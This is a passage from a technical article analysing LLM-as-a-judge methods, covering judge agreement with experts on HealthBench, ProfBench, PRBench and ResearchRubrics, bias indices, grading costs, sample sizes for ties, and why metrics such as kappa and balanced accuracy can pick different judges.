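Physicians can also disagree because a criterion is badly written. Hisada and colleagues found examples when they reviewed HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria. One gave 10 points to a reply that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines". The reply's statement is correct, so a physician who reads the criterion literally would mark it "not met", while one who guesses what the writer meant would mark it "met". Another rubric gave 7 points for suggesting a split or skipped antidepressant dose, but took away 10 for recommending that without advising the user to consult a psychiatrist. More than a third of the problems the researchers corrected came from the original rubrics.

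When physicians agree closely, the same judge can do much better. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* had two physicians grade 197 items based on HealthBench. They agreed almost completely (kappa 0.897), and GPT-4.1 matched the final labels 95.9% of the time. On the original judge test, the physicians' agreement and pass rate imply a kappa of only about 0.36. The items and the task were different, so clearer criteria may not fully explain the improvement.

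Google Research tried to improve agreement by replacing rating scales in health rubrics with a larger number of precise yes/no questions, which leave less room for interpretation. HealthBench's criteria already have yes/no answers, but a yes/no question can still be vague.

Borgohain and Mariathas's results suggest that vague wording isn't the main cause of disagreement. If a few badly written criteria were responsible, which criterion was being graded would explain much of the variation in disagreement, but it explains only 4% to 7%. All 34 criteria could still be vague to a similar degree. They were written to fit many different conversations, and a vote of three language models classed about 70% of them as calling for a value judgment. However, the effect of missing context suggests that the problem is often in the conversation, which rewording the criterion wouldn't fix.

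The two readings call for different remedies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous items, differing interpretations and simple mistakes, which all look the same in a single disagreement rate. Having the same physicians regrade some cases weeks later would help separate them. If physicians often contradicted themselves, averaging more grades per case would give better labels. If each physician was consistent but they disagreed with one another, more grades would only measure the disagreement more precisely, and someone would have to add the missing information or decide what the criterion means.

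## ProfBench and the ranking of more than forty judges

JudgeEval compared five backends, all from OpenAI. In October 2025, NVIDIA released *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 40 models as judges of professional reports and gave a price for each. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the paper's method for scoring and choosing a judge is still instructive.

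### Experts who graded their own tasks

ProfBench has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. They resemble work that an expert might give a junior colleague. One is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raises money, and another is to find the pH at several points in a titration.

Thirty-eight experts with a PhD, an MBA or comparable work experience wrote the tasks. The expert who wrote a task also wrote its 15 to 59 criteria and graded three responses to it, from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. A reviewer checked each stage. The grading produced 7,347 graded pairs of a response and a criterion. The experts marked 51.6% of the criteria as met for o3, 47.4% for Grok 4 and 45.2% for R1, so the labels are nearly balanced between met and unmet.

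Two other experts in the same field regraded 1,127 of the pairs. Agreement was very high, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) at 0.912. At a pass rate of 48%, chance agreement is about 0.50, so two experts agreed on about 96% of pairs, compared with 77.5% for HealthBench's physicians. The class-averaged F1 between two experts would also be about 96 out of 100. The best judge scored 79.2, so the judges were clearly worse than the experts on ProfBench.

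Chemistry may be an exception. No judge scored above 70.2 there, although several reached 89 or 90 in physics. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker judges overall, scored 69.3 in chemistry, while GPT-5 at high effort scored 68.2. Because a small model did as well as one of the strongest models of its time, the low scores may come from problems with the labels or the criteria.

One of the judge "errors" that Wang and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. The criterion required a response to identify the reaction that forms a ylide, a reactive phosphorus compound, as a substitution. The judge marked it "not met" on the grounds that substitution makes a phosphonium salt and a base then removes a proton from the salt to form the ylide. That is the textbook account, but the gold label was "met". The regraders may have agreed less in chemistry than in other fields, but the researchers don't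 report kappa by field.

### F1 minus a bias index

A judge in ProfBench receives a response and one criterion, without the original task, and answers yes or no. Wang and colleagues compute a pooled class-averaged F1 and subtract a penalty for treating the three response models unequally. They use the penalty because they are concerned about self-enhancement bias, the tendency of language models to favour their own answers or those of related models.

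The calculation has three steps:

1. For each response model, subtract the experts' pass rate from the judge's. A positive result means that the judge was too lenient with that model.
2. Subtract the lowest of the three results from the highest. This is the bias index.
3. Subtract the bias index from F1 to get the overall score.

For example, GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, gave o3's responses a pass rate that was 14.5 points too low. The rate it gave was 2.1 points too low for R1's responses and 0.7 too low for Grok 4's. Its bias index is therefore −0.7 − (−14.5) = 13.8. Its F1 was 67.9, so its overall score is 67.9 − 13.8 = 54.1.

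A judge's F1 does not show whether it is equally strict with every model. NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra had an F1 of 69.6, similar to GPT-4.1-nano's, and was also too strict, but by about the same amount with all three models (10.0, 11.4 and 9.2 points), so its bias index is only 2.2. Applying GPT-4.1-nano's errors to the experts' pass rates above would give o3 about 37%, R1 43% and Grok 4 47%, moving o3 from first place to last. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1-nano and o3, so this bias is the opposite of self-enhancement.

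The index does not count errors that affect all models equally. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 8B was too strict by 26.5 to 30.0 points, but its index is just 3.5. An equal error does little harm if one judge grades every model and only the ranking matters, but it is a problem when comparing scores from different judges. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following, three judges graded the same responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 61.2% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6.

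### How much of the bias index is chance

The overall score treats one point of bias as exactly as bad as one lost point of F1. Wang and colleagues don't justify this choice, and it determines the order of the top three judges:

| Judge | F1 | Bias index | F1 − index | F1 − 2 × index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
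| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 78.4 | 0.3 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on F1 alone and last if bias counts double.

The index is also noisy. The researchers tested the judges on 3,486 pairs, or about 1,162 for each response model. If an impartial judge got 21% of verdicts wrong, with wrongful passes and wrongful fails equally likely, each of its three bias figures would have a standard error of √(0.21 / 1,162), or 1.3 points. The highest of three such figures exceeds the lowest by about 1.7 standard errors on average, so this judge's expected bias index would be about 2.3 rather than zero.

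That calculation assumes independent errors. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way for all three responses would have a lower index, while errors that cluster within tasks could raise it. Still, the top 40 entries have indices between 0.3 and 3.7, so most of the differences among them could be due to chance, but GPT-4.1-nano's index of 13.8 is too high for chance to explain.

Wang and colleagues ran a permutation test on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They randomly reassigned the responses to the three models 10,000 times and recalculated the index each time. The real index was typical of the shuffled ones (p ≈ 0.56), which they interpret as evidence that the judge is fair. It also means they couldn't distinguish this judge's index from noise, so small differences in the index aren't a good basis for choosing between judges.

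The index uses only three response models, which is a bigger limitation. None came from Google or Anthropic, so Gemini's low index doesn't show whether Gemini favours its own reports. The official ProfBench judge, gpt-oss-120b, grades reports by dozens of models, including itself, but the index covers only three of them. Wang and colleagues say having experts grade more models would be too expensive. They suggest two alternative measures, the standard deviation of the three bias figures and the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, but both use the same three figures.

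Even for the three models tested, a low index doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. ProfBench's final scores weight each criterion by importance, and the index does not. These are the weighted scores:

| Response model | Experts | Official judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.7 | 53.5 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 51.8 | 50.5 | −1.3 |
| R1-0528 | 46.1 | 46.8 | +0.7 |

The judge increased o3's lead over Grok 4 from 0.9 points to 3.0. This 2.1-point increase is about four times the judge's published bias index of 0.5.

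### What the judges cost

NVIDIA's *ProfBench* leaderboard has 59 entries for judges, because it lists each reasoning setting separately. NVIDIA last evaluated them on September 20, 2025. It updated a separate leaderboard for writing reports in June 2026, but added no newer judges. The costs below are for grading all 3,486 pairs once, at list prices and without discounts for caching:

| Judge | F1 | Bias index | Overall | Cost |
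|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 78.4 | 0.3 | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 77.3 | 0.6 | 76.7 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 77.9 | 1.2 | 76.7 | $17.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 77.5 | 1.9 | 75.6 | $0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7 | 2.6 | 74.1 | $0.22 |
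| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 74.0 | 3.1 | 70.9 | $62.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.9 | 13.8 | 54.1 | $0.56 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro at a fifth of the cost, and gpt-oss-120b at low effort came within 1.5 points of Pro at about an eightieth of the cost. The most expensive judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B, which cost less than 1% as much.

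Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's F1 of 41.5 looks like the result of a technical fault. It is well below the 50 expected from guessing, even though the model's pass rates were within 1.4 points of the experts'. The non-reasoning version scored 75.5. The researchers don't comment on the result.

The models without reasoning generated a single token per verdict, "Yes" or "No". Turning on reasoning raised the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash from $1.87 to $7.92, of Claude Sonnet 4 from $20.06 to $62.64, and of DeepSeek-V3.1 from $1.11 to $2.94. Wang and colleagues say that models without reasoning are two to three orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than reasoning models. The number of output tokens differs by that much, but the cost differs much less, because both kinds of judge must read about 1,600 input tokens per criterion.

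In early experiments with GPT-4.1, asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No" lowered performance by 2.2 points, and asking for 1 or 0 lowered it by 4.5. Lengthening the instructions, for example by telling the model it was an expert grader, didn't help.

### More reasoning and larger models

Seven of the judges, all from OpenAI, ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Here is how they changed from low to high:

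| Judge | F1 | Bias index | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.1 → 78.3 | 1.8 → 2.3 | $11.58 → $30.34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.8 → 77.7 | 2.1 → 2.4 | $2.05 → $4.88 |
| GPT-5-nano | 75.4 → 76.9 | 1.8 → 5.0 | $0.48 → $2.11 |
| o3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 2.3 → 1.5 | $14.01 → $21.04 |
| o4-mini | 78.5 → 78.4 | 1.7 → 2.6 | $7.80 → $10.93 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.5 → 77.9 | 1.9 → 3.5 | $0.28 → $0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.3 → 78.4 | 0.6 → 3.0 | $0.50 → $0.88 |

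From low to high reasoning effort, F1 rose for five of the seven judges, by at most 1.5 points, and the bias index rose for six. Only GPT-5-mini had a higher overall score at high effort.

Wang and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may strengthen self-enhancement bias, because most of the judges became more lenient towards o3's responses. If self-preference were the cause, o3 should show the effect most clearly, but it became less lenient towards its own responses. Its pass rate for them was 3.8 points too high at low effort and 2.0 points too high at high effort. Many of these changes in leniency are also small enough to be noise.

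Raising the three GPT-5 models from minimal to low reasoning effort had a much larger effect. Their bias indices fell from between 5.1 and 8.2 to about 2, and GPT-5-nano's F1 rose from 63.2 to 75.4. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) likewise found that models with thinking turned on were more accurate, by 10.5 points in one comparison, and less affected by several kinds of bias. The two results are compatible if some reasoning reduces bias but further reasoning adds little.

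The value of extra reasoning effort depends on the task and the model. In a review of individual cases, *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped when a judge had to check steps in mathematics or code. It made little difference when the answer was obvious, and it could make judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

Grayzel found that gpt-oss-120b's agreement with human grades of mathematical proofs rose from 0.72 at minimal reasoning effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 0.84 when its reasoning and cost roughly quadrupled. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of computer-using agents, found that a smaller model at higher effort often beat a larger one at lower effort, for less money. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, reran three recent judges at high effort on nine sets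 of human grades, and their main conclusions didn't change.

The gains from larger models also levelled off quite early. GPT-4.1-mini scored 20.8 points higher overall than GPT-4.1-nano, with more than half of the gain coming from lower bias. The full GPT-4.1 scored only 0.5 points higher than the mini version, with no better F1, and cost five times as much. Among Meta's models, Llama 3.1 405B scored 71.6 overall, below the newer and smaller Llama 3.3 70B at 74.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that better post-training can matter more than size.

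### Choosing a judge on the data that scores it

The official judge is the mixed-effort version of gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model did better at high effort in physics, in chemistry and on criteria about style, and better at low effort on the rest, so they used each setting where it did better. The mix scored 78.2, 1.5 points more than low effort alone. That equals the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 2% of its cost.

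However, the researchers found this pattern in the same results they then used to score the mix. They could have used the private half of ProfBench's tasks as an independent test, but they ran the judges only on the public half. The mix has the same scores as high effort in physics (89.5), chemistry (68.9) and style (80.8), so they may have recombined verdicts they already had.

Choosing this way inflates the score. Suppose the two settings are equally good in a field but disagree on 8% of its roughly 870 pairs. The measured gap between them would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, and picking the higher-scoring setting each time would add about 0.4 points on average. The mix's F1 is only 0.3 points higher than that of high effort alone. The rest of its advantage comes from a drop in the bias index from 3.0 to 0.5, which could also be luck.

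A real benefit from high effort should appear in several models, so the other six judges provide a partial check. In physics, four of the six improved from low to high effort. In chemistry, only GPT-5-mini improved and four got worse, so choosing high effort for chemistry looks like fitting to noise. In consulting, gpt-oss-120b itself scored higher at high effort (80.8 against 79.0), yet the mix uses low effort there except on style criteria.

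gpt-oss-120b is still a reasonable choice, because at low effort it scored 76.7 for 50 cents without any mixing. The claim that the mix matches Gemini 2.5 Pro is less well supported. The researchers could test it by settling on the rule beforehand and running it once on the private half, which would cost about 80 cents.

### Seventy cents against $1,320

Wang and colleagues write that their judge costs $0.70, compared with $1,320 for "PaperBench JudgeEval". The $1,320 is the cost of grading all 20 PaperBench papers once, not the five in JudgeEval. A judge also has much less to read in ProfBench, where a response is a report of about 5,000 characters, than in PaperBench, where an attempt is a whole code repository.

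The token counts that Starace and colleagues published make it possible to separate the reasons for the difference:

| | ProfBench, gpt-oss-120b mix | PaperBench, o3-mini | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $0.70 | $1,320 | 1,886 |
| Criteria graded | 3,486 | 8,316 | 2.4 |
| Cost per criterion | $0.0002 | $0.16 | 790 |
| Tokens per criterion | 1,965 | 125,000 | 64 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.10 | $1.27 | 12 |

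The total ratio is the product of three others: 2.4 for the number of criteria, 64 for the tokens per criterion and 12 for the price per token. The judge's lower price therefore explains a twelvefold saving, and the remaining factor of about 150 comes from ProfBench having fewer criteria and using fewer tokens on each.

Swapping the models gives a similar result. The ProfBench costs imply that gpt-oss-120b was priced at about $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.31 per million output tokens. At those prices, processing PaperBench's tokens would cost about $82. Conversely, o4-mini, which had the same list price as o3-mini, graded ProfBench at high effort for $10.93.

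NVlabs' *ProfBench* code page also compares the $12 cost of a ProfBench run with about $8,000 for PaperBench "when all use OpenAI o3". But the $8,000 is for an agent's attempts at the papers, and that agent used o1, not o3. The $12 pays for writing four reports on each of 40 tasks.

A judge that does well on short reports may also do worse on long material. In 2026, Peng and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with newer models. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, its balanced accuracy was 88.9, 5.8 points below the best judge's. On coding-agent logs averaging 49,400 tokens, it was 77.1, 12.3 points below the best. PaperBench's repositories are more like the coding logs, so grading them for $82 could produce many more wrong verdicts than ProfBench's scores suggest.

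## PRBench, ResearchRubrics and the second expert

On ProfBench, even the best judge was clearly worse than a second expert. On PRBench, released a month later in November 2025, two of the three candidate judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,100 tasks in finance and law, collected from 182 professionals, along with 19,356 criteria. The question in one task is how to keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without being forced to sell. One of its criteria, worth 10 points, requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers. Experts who hadn't written the tasks reviewed the criteria and found 93.9% of them justified.

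For the judge test, two experts and each candidate judge graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. At PRBench's average of 17.6 criteria per task, each grader gave roughly 3,550 verdicts. A judge's score is its average agreement with the two experts:

| Grader | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
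| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are slightly above the expert on kappa and slightly below on F1.

### How kappa and F1 can disagree

If two graders have the same pass rate *p* and disagree on a share *d* of the criteria, the formulas used for HealthBench's physicians give:

class-averaged F1 = 1 − *d* / (4*p*(1 − *p*))

kappa = 1 − *d* / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

So F1 is exactly (1 + kappa) / 2, and the two metrics always rank graders the same way. They can come apart when one grader is more lenient than the other. Suppose an expert marked 100 of 200 criteria as met, and another expert and a lenient judge graded the same criteria:

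| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Kappa | Class-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other expert | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Lenient judge | 100 | 39 | 0 | 61 | 0.610 | 0.797 |

The judge made one fewer error, which gives it the higher kappa. But all its errors were marking unmet criteria as "met", which lowered its F1 for "not met" to 0.76, and its higher F1 for "met" doesn't fully make up for that.

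Real judges differ from experts in this way. On a set of legal tasks, *CalibratedRubric* found that judges marked 56–63% of criteria as met, while human graders marked 47%. This has only a small effect on the metrics. With a 16-point gap between pass rates, a kappa of 0.60 corresponds to an F1 of 0.795 instead of 0.800.

It also works in only one direction. If *g* is the gap between the two pass rates and *D* is their sum multiplied by two minus their sum, then:

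kappa = (*D*(2F1 − 1) + *g*²) / (*D* + *g*²)

Adding *g*² to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 moves it closer to 1, so a gap can only raise kappa relative to F1. Class-averaged F1 therefore can't be higher than (1 + kappa) / 2. The three judges' F1 scores are within this limit, but the other expert's published F1 of 0.813 exceeds the limit of 0.795.

Something is therefore wrong or unexplained in the expert's row. Averaging over experts or tasks doesn't remove the limit if both metrics are averaged in the same way, but Akyürek and colleagues may have pooled the grades for one metric and not the other, or there may be a misprint. The other macro-F1 formula, which Opitz suggests treating as a measure of agreement between two annotators, could give 0.813 if the experts' pass rates were about 18 points apart. However, that formula never gives less than (1 + kappa) / 2, which is 0.768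 for Claude Haiku. Haiku's reported score is 0.765, so no single formula fits the whole column.

If the expert's kappa is correct, both leading judges slightly beat the expert on both metrics. If the expert's F1 is correct instead, the expert's kappa must be at least 0.626, and both judges are slightly behind. The gap is at most about 0.02 either way, so the practical conclusion is the same.

### Taking the cheaper judge

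Akyürek and colleagues considered the judges' scores comparable, apart from Claude Haiku's, and chose o4-mini because it cost less, although GPT-4.1 scored 0.002 higher on kappa and 0.001 higher on F1. Scale AI also uses o4-mini as the judge on the public leaderboard it runs for PRBench.

The saving may have been modest. At ProfBench's cost per verdict, grading all of PRBench's criteria for 20 models would cost about $870 to $1,210 with o4-mini, depending on reasoning effort, and $1,260 with GPT-4.1.

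The test covers responses from only two of the 20 models that PRBench evaluates, so it can't show whether o4-mini is equally fair to the other 18.

### How ResearchRubrics collected its labels

*ResearchRubrics*, also from November 2025, tests deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria and gave the prompts to agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Nine expert annotators graded the 303 reports, producing 7,779 gold labels if they applied every criterion.

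ResearchRubrics defines an expert as someone with a strong STEM background who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks, not as a specialist in each prompt's subject, though contributors worked only on subjects they knew. PRBench's experts are lawyers and finance professionals.

Each criterion can be satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a partial grade earns half the points. The researchers scored three judges on these three grades and again after merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". These are the class-averaged F1 scores, averaged here over the three agents:

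| Judge | Two grades | Three grades | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 | 0.561 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.734 | 0.529 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5 | 0.723 | 0.546 | 0.177 |

The individual scores range from 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues write that the judges remain 12 to 17 points below "best human agreement", but they publish no scores for one human against another. A human score of about 0.88 would produce roughly that range of gaps. It isn't clear whether the human agreement they cite comes from their own annotators, or whether any two of them graded the same report.

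### Did dropping partial credit help?

Sharma and colleagues say the gain of about 20 points confirms that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. The average gain in the table is 18.5 points, but much of it would appear even if merging the grades had no benefit.

A judge that guesses at random, giving each grade as often as the experts do, gets a class-averaged F1 of 1/3 with three grades and 1/2 with two. After the same correction for chance as for JudgeEval's criterion types, the average judge with three grades is (0.545 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 32% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The same 32% with two grades would give an F1 of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, so the higher chance level with two grades explains about 11 of the 18.5 points.

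The other seven points aren't evidence of better grading either. The researchers describe merging existing verdicts, not asking anyone to grade again with two options, and the judge prompt they publish offers all three. Merging removes every disagreement between "partially" and "not satisfied", whatever caused it. Here is an invented set of 100 criteria with scores close to the real ones:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not |
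|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: satisfied | 47 | 7 | 6 |
| Expert: partially | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert: not | 6 | 4 | 15 |

With three grades, the F1 scores are 0.78, 0.27 and 0.60, and their mean is 0.55. "Partially satisfied" has the lowest F1 and a third of the weight in the mean, although the expert used it for only 15 criteria. The merge removes eight disagreements and raises the class-averaged F1 to 0.73, although the graders' original grades are unchanged. Kappa rises only from 0.39 to 0.46.

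The claim about telling reports apart has somewhat better support. Google's agent came first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third under both schemes, and the gap between first and last was 11 points with three grades and 13 with two. But this compares only three agents, and Perplexity's was far behind the other two.

Merging grades can also make scoring more lenient on criteria with negative points, although Sharma and colleagues describe the two-grade version as strict compliance. In their example, a report partly makes the mistake of giving blanket statements without citations, which is worth −4 points. It loses 2 points under three grades and none under two, so its total rises from 3 to 5.

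### Partial credit without a partial grade

Even when a criterion has only two grades, each grader has to decide how much is enough to meet it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, a 2026 paper on the Thai bar exam, three examiners gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The candidate had applied the right section of the law without naming it. Two examiners gave substantial credit for the reasoning, and the third gave almost none. They would probably still disagree if a rubric asked whether the answer "identifies Section 1023/1".

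*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar problem with met/not-met grades. When experts marked a criterion as unmet, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts overall. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the judges and experts interpreted partial fulfilment differently.

Clearer criteria might help more than fewer grades. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points with two grades. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points, almost to the level of guessing for one agent. The model was told to add facts and definitions, at around 100 words per criterion, so the judge may have been checking stricter requirements than the experts had used. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), however, tested a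 one-step rewrite on three datasets and found no detectable change in agreement with humans.

A direct test of partial credit would give some graders two options and others three, on the same reports, and have at least two people in each group grade every criterion.

### The human line, then the price

PRBench's choice of o4-mini suggests a simple rule for choosing a judge:

1. Measure how well one expert agrees with another.
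2. Discard the judges that fall below that line.
3. Choose the cheapest of the rest.

PRBench shows why the line needs a margin. If a judge had to match the expert's published F1 exactly, all three candidates would fail.

On ResearchRubrics, the rule would discard every judge, because the best one is about 12 points short. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless consider automated grading feasible, partly because their scores exceed HealthBench's 0.709. But HealthBench's score is a poor substitute for a human baseline on ResearchRubrics. It was slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another, so a higher score on other material can still be further from what experts achieve on that material.

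Researchers have drawn the line in several ways:

- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the range over pairs of five experts. On one measure, the judge's kappa was 0.77 and the experts' ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This is lenient if the bar is the lowest pair, since one careless expert can lower it for every judge.
- *Judge's Verdict* (2025) accepts any judge within one standard deviation of the human average, a kappa of 0.801 on 1,994 items with three annotations each. Twenty-three models fell within that band and four were above it, which leaves price plenty to decide.
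- *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human in turn, using the other humans as the standard. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it can replace the humans if it beats at least half of them.
- *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a panel that includes the model agrees internally about as well as an all-human panel. It works even when different people graded different items. The paper advises reporting the human agreement too, because a judge can match experts who barely agree with one another and still produce useless labels.

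None of these methods can detect a mistake that the judge and the experts share.

### How large a sample makes a tie

A small test will fail to find a difference between almost any two judges, and the rule then selects the cheaper one, however bad it is. Two judges should count as tied only if the test has ruled out a difference large enough to matter.

*BLUEX v2* compared its judge with two human reviewers on 200 criteria, which is too few to settle much. The reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, and the judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Since every verdict is true or false, the published agreement rates imply that the judge disagreed with both reviewers on 18 criteria, while the second reviewer differed from the other two on 8 and the first reviewer on 3.

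With the first reviewer as the standard, the judge made 21 errors and the second reviewer made 11. The judge and the second reviewer differed on 26 criteria, and the second reviewer was right on 18 of them. Two equally good graders would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With the second reviewer as the standard, the split is 18 to 3 in favor of the first reviewer, which is very unlikely to be chance. So the 200 criteria show clearly that the judge is worse than the first reviewer, but not that it is worse than the second. These calculations treat the criteria as independent, although they come from only 11 exam subquestions.

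The required sample depends on the largest deficit someone would accept. Suppose two judges are equally accurate and give different verdicts on a share *r* of the criteria. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval rules out a deficit of size *m*, the number of independent criteria needed is about:

*n* = 7.85 × *r* / *m*²

The table assumes that *r* is 15%. The last two columns also assume 35 verdicts per task, as in PRBench, with a correlation of 0.05 within tasks, which multiplies the required number by 2.7:

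| Largest acceptable deficit in accuracy | Independent criteria | Criteria grouped in tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 470 | 1,270 | 36 |
| 3 points | 1,310 | 3,530 | 101 |
| 2 points | 2,940 | 7,950 | 227 |
| 1 point | 11,770 | 31,800 | 908 |

On these assumptions, PRBench's 101 tasks are enough to show that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 are within three points of each other, and Claude Haiku's deficit of nearly four points in F1 is probably real. But the test is far too small to show which of the leading judges is better, or whether either beats the expert.

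*AltRA-Test* reports that around 100 annotated items are often enough for its test, which compares whole panels. For two judges under the assumptions above, 100 independent criteria could rule out only deficits of about 11 points or more. *Agreement Without Alignment* compared two rubric versions on HealthBench and found a difference of −0.007 in class-averaged F1, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.013. That would count as a tie with a margin of 0.03, but not 0.02.

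## Two judges on one gold set, and metrics that disagree about the winner

A rule for choosing a judge needs a metric, and different metrics can choose different judges. Collot and colleagues give an example from Meta, in which two judges looked for safety violations in the same 1,000 replies. The gold labels marked 83 replies (8.3%) as violations, so "positive" here means a violation. The replies themselves are proprietary, but these are the counts:

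| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 20 | 784 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 36 | 848 |

The counts give the scores below. The last column adds an imaginary judge that never reports a violation.

| Metric | Judge A | Judge B | Never reports one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Precision | 0.321 | 0.405 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.759 | 0.566 | 0 |
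| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1 |
| F1 for violations | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0 |
| Class-averaged F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.478 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.500 |

Accuracy, both kinds of F1 and kappa choose judge B, while balanced accuracy chooses judge A.

Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. Accuracy counts every error equally, so judge A scores lower because it makes 48 more errors. Balanced accuracy divides the violations found by 83 and the false alarms by 917, so finding one more violation offsets about 11 false alarms, and judge A scores higher.

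The other metrics lie between these two, and for most of them the winner depends on the share of violations in the gold set. If both judges kept their recall and specificity, judge A would overtake judge B on F1 once violations made up more than 11.5% of the replies. It would do so on kappa at 14.5%, on class-averaged F1 at 15.5% and on accuracy at 27%. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy at any share.

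Judge A's lead is less certain than it looks, because its recall was measured on only 83 violations. If the two judges had graded separate samples, the 95% interval for its lead in balanced accuracy would run from about −0.01 to 0.13. They graded the same replies, so a paired comparison might give a narrower interval, but it would require knowing which replies each judge got wrong.

### Where Youden's J comes from

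Collot and colleagues defend balanced accuracy by looking at what the judge is for. Researchers use it to measure how often each model does something, and then compare the models. Let *x* be a model's true rate of violations and *y* the rate the judge reports. TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus specificity. The judge reports the violations it catches plus its false alarms:

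*y* = TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *x*

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models, the FPR at the front cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

*y*₁ − *y*₂ = (TPR − FPR) × (*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The judge therefore shrinks the true difference by the factor TPR − FPR. This is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative for one that tends to get things backwards. It is also a rescaled balanced accuracy:

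J = recall + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

J is 0.614 for judge A and 0.491 for judge B. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 8% of its replies and another in 20%. Judge A would flag about 19.4% of the first model's replies and 26.8% of the second's, while judge B would flag about 11.5% and 17.3%. The true gap of 12 points shrinks to 7.4 with judge A and 5.9 with judge B.

Judge B's estimated violation rate is closer to the truth, though. On the gold set it is 11.6%, compared with 19.6% for judge A and a true rate of 8.3%. Judge B would be the better choice for getting a rough, uncorrected rate for one model of this kind.

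### A bigger gap can also be a noisier one

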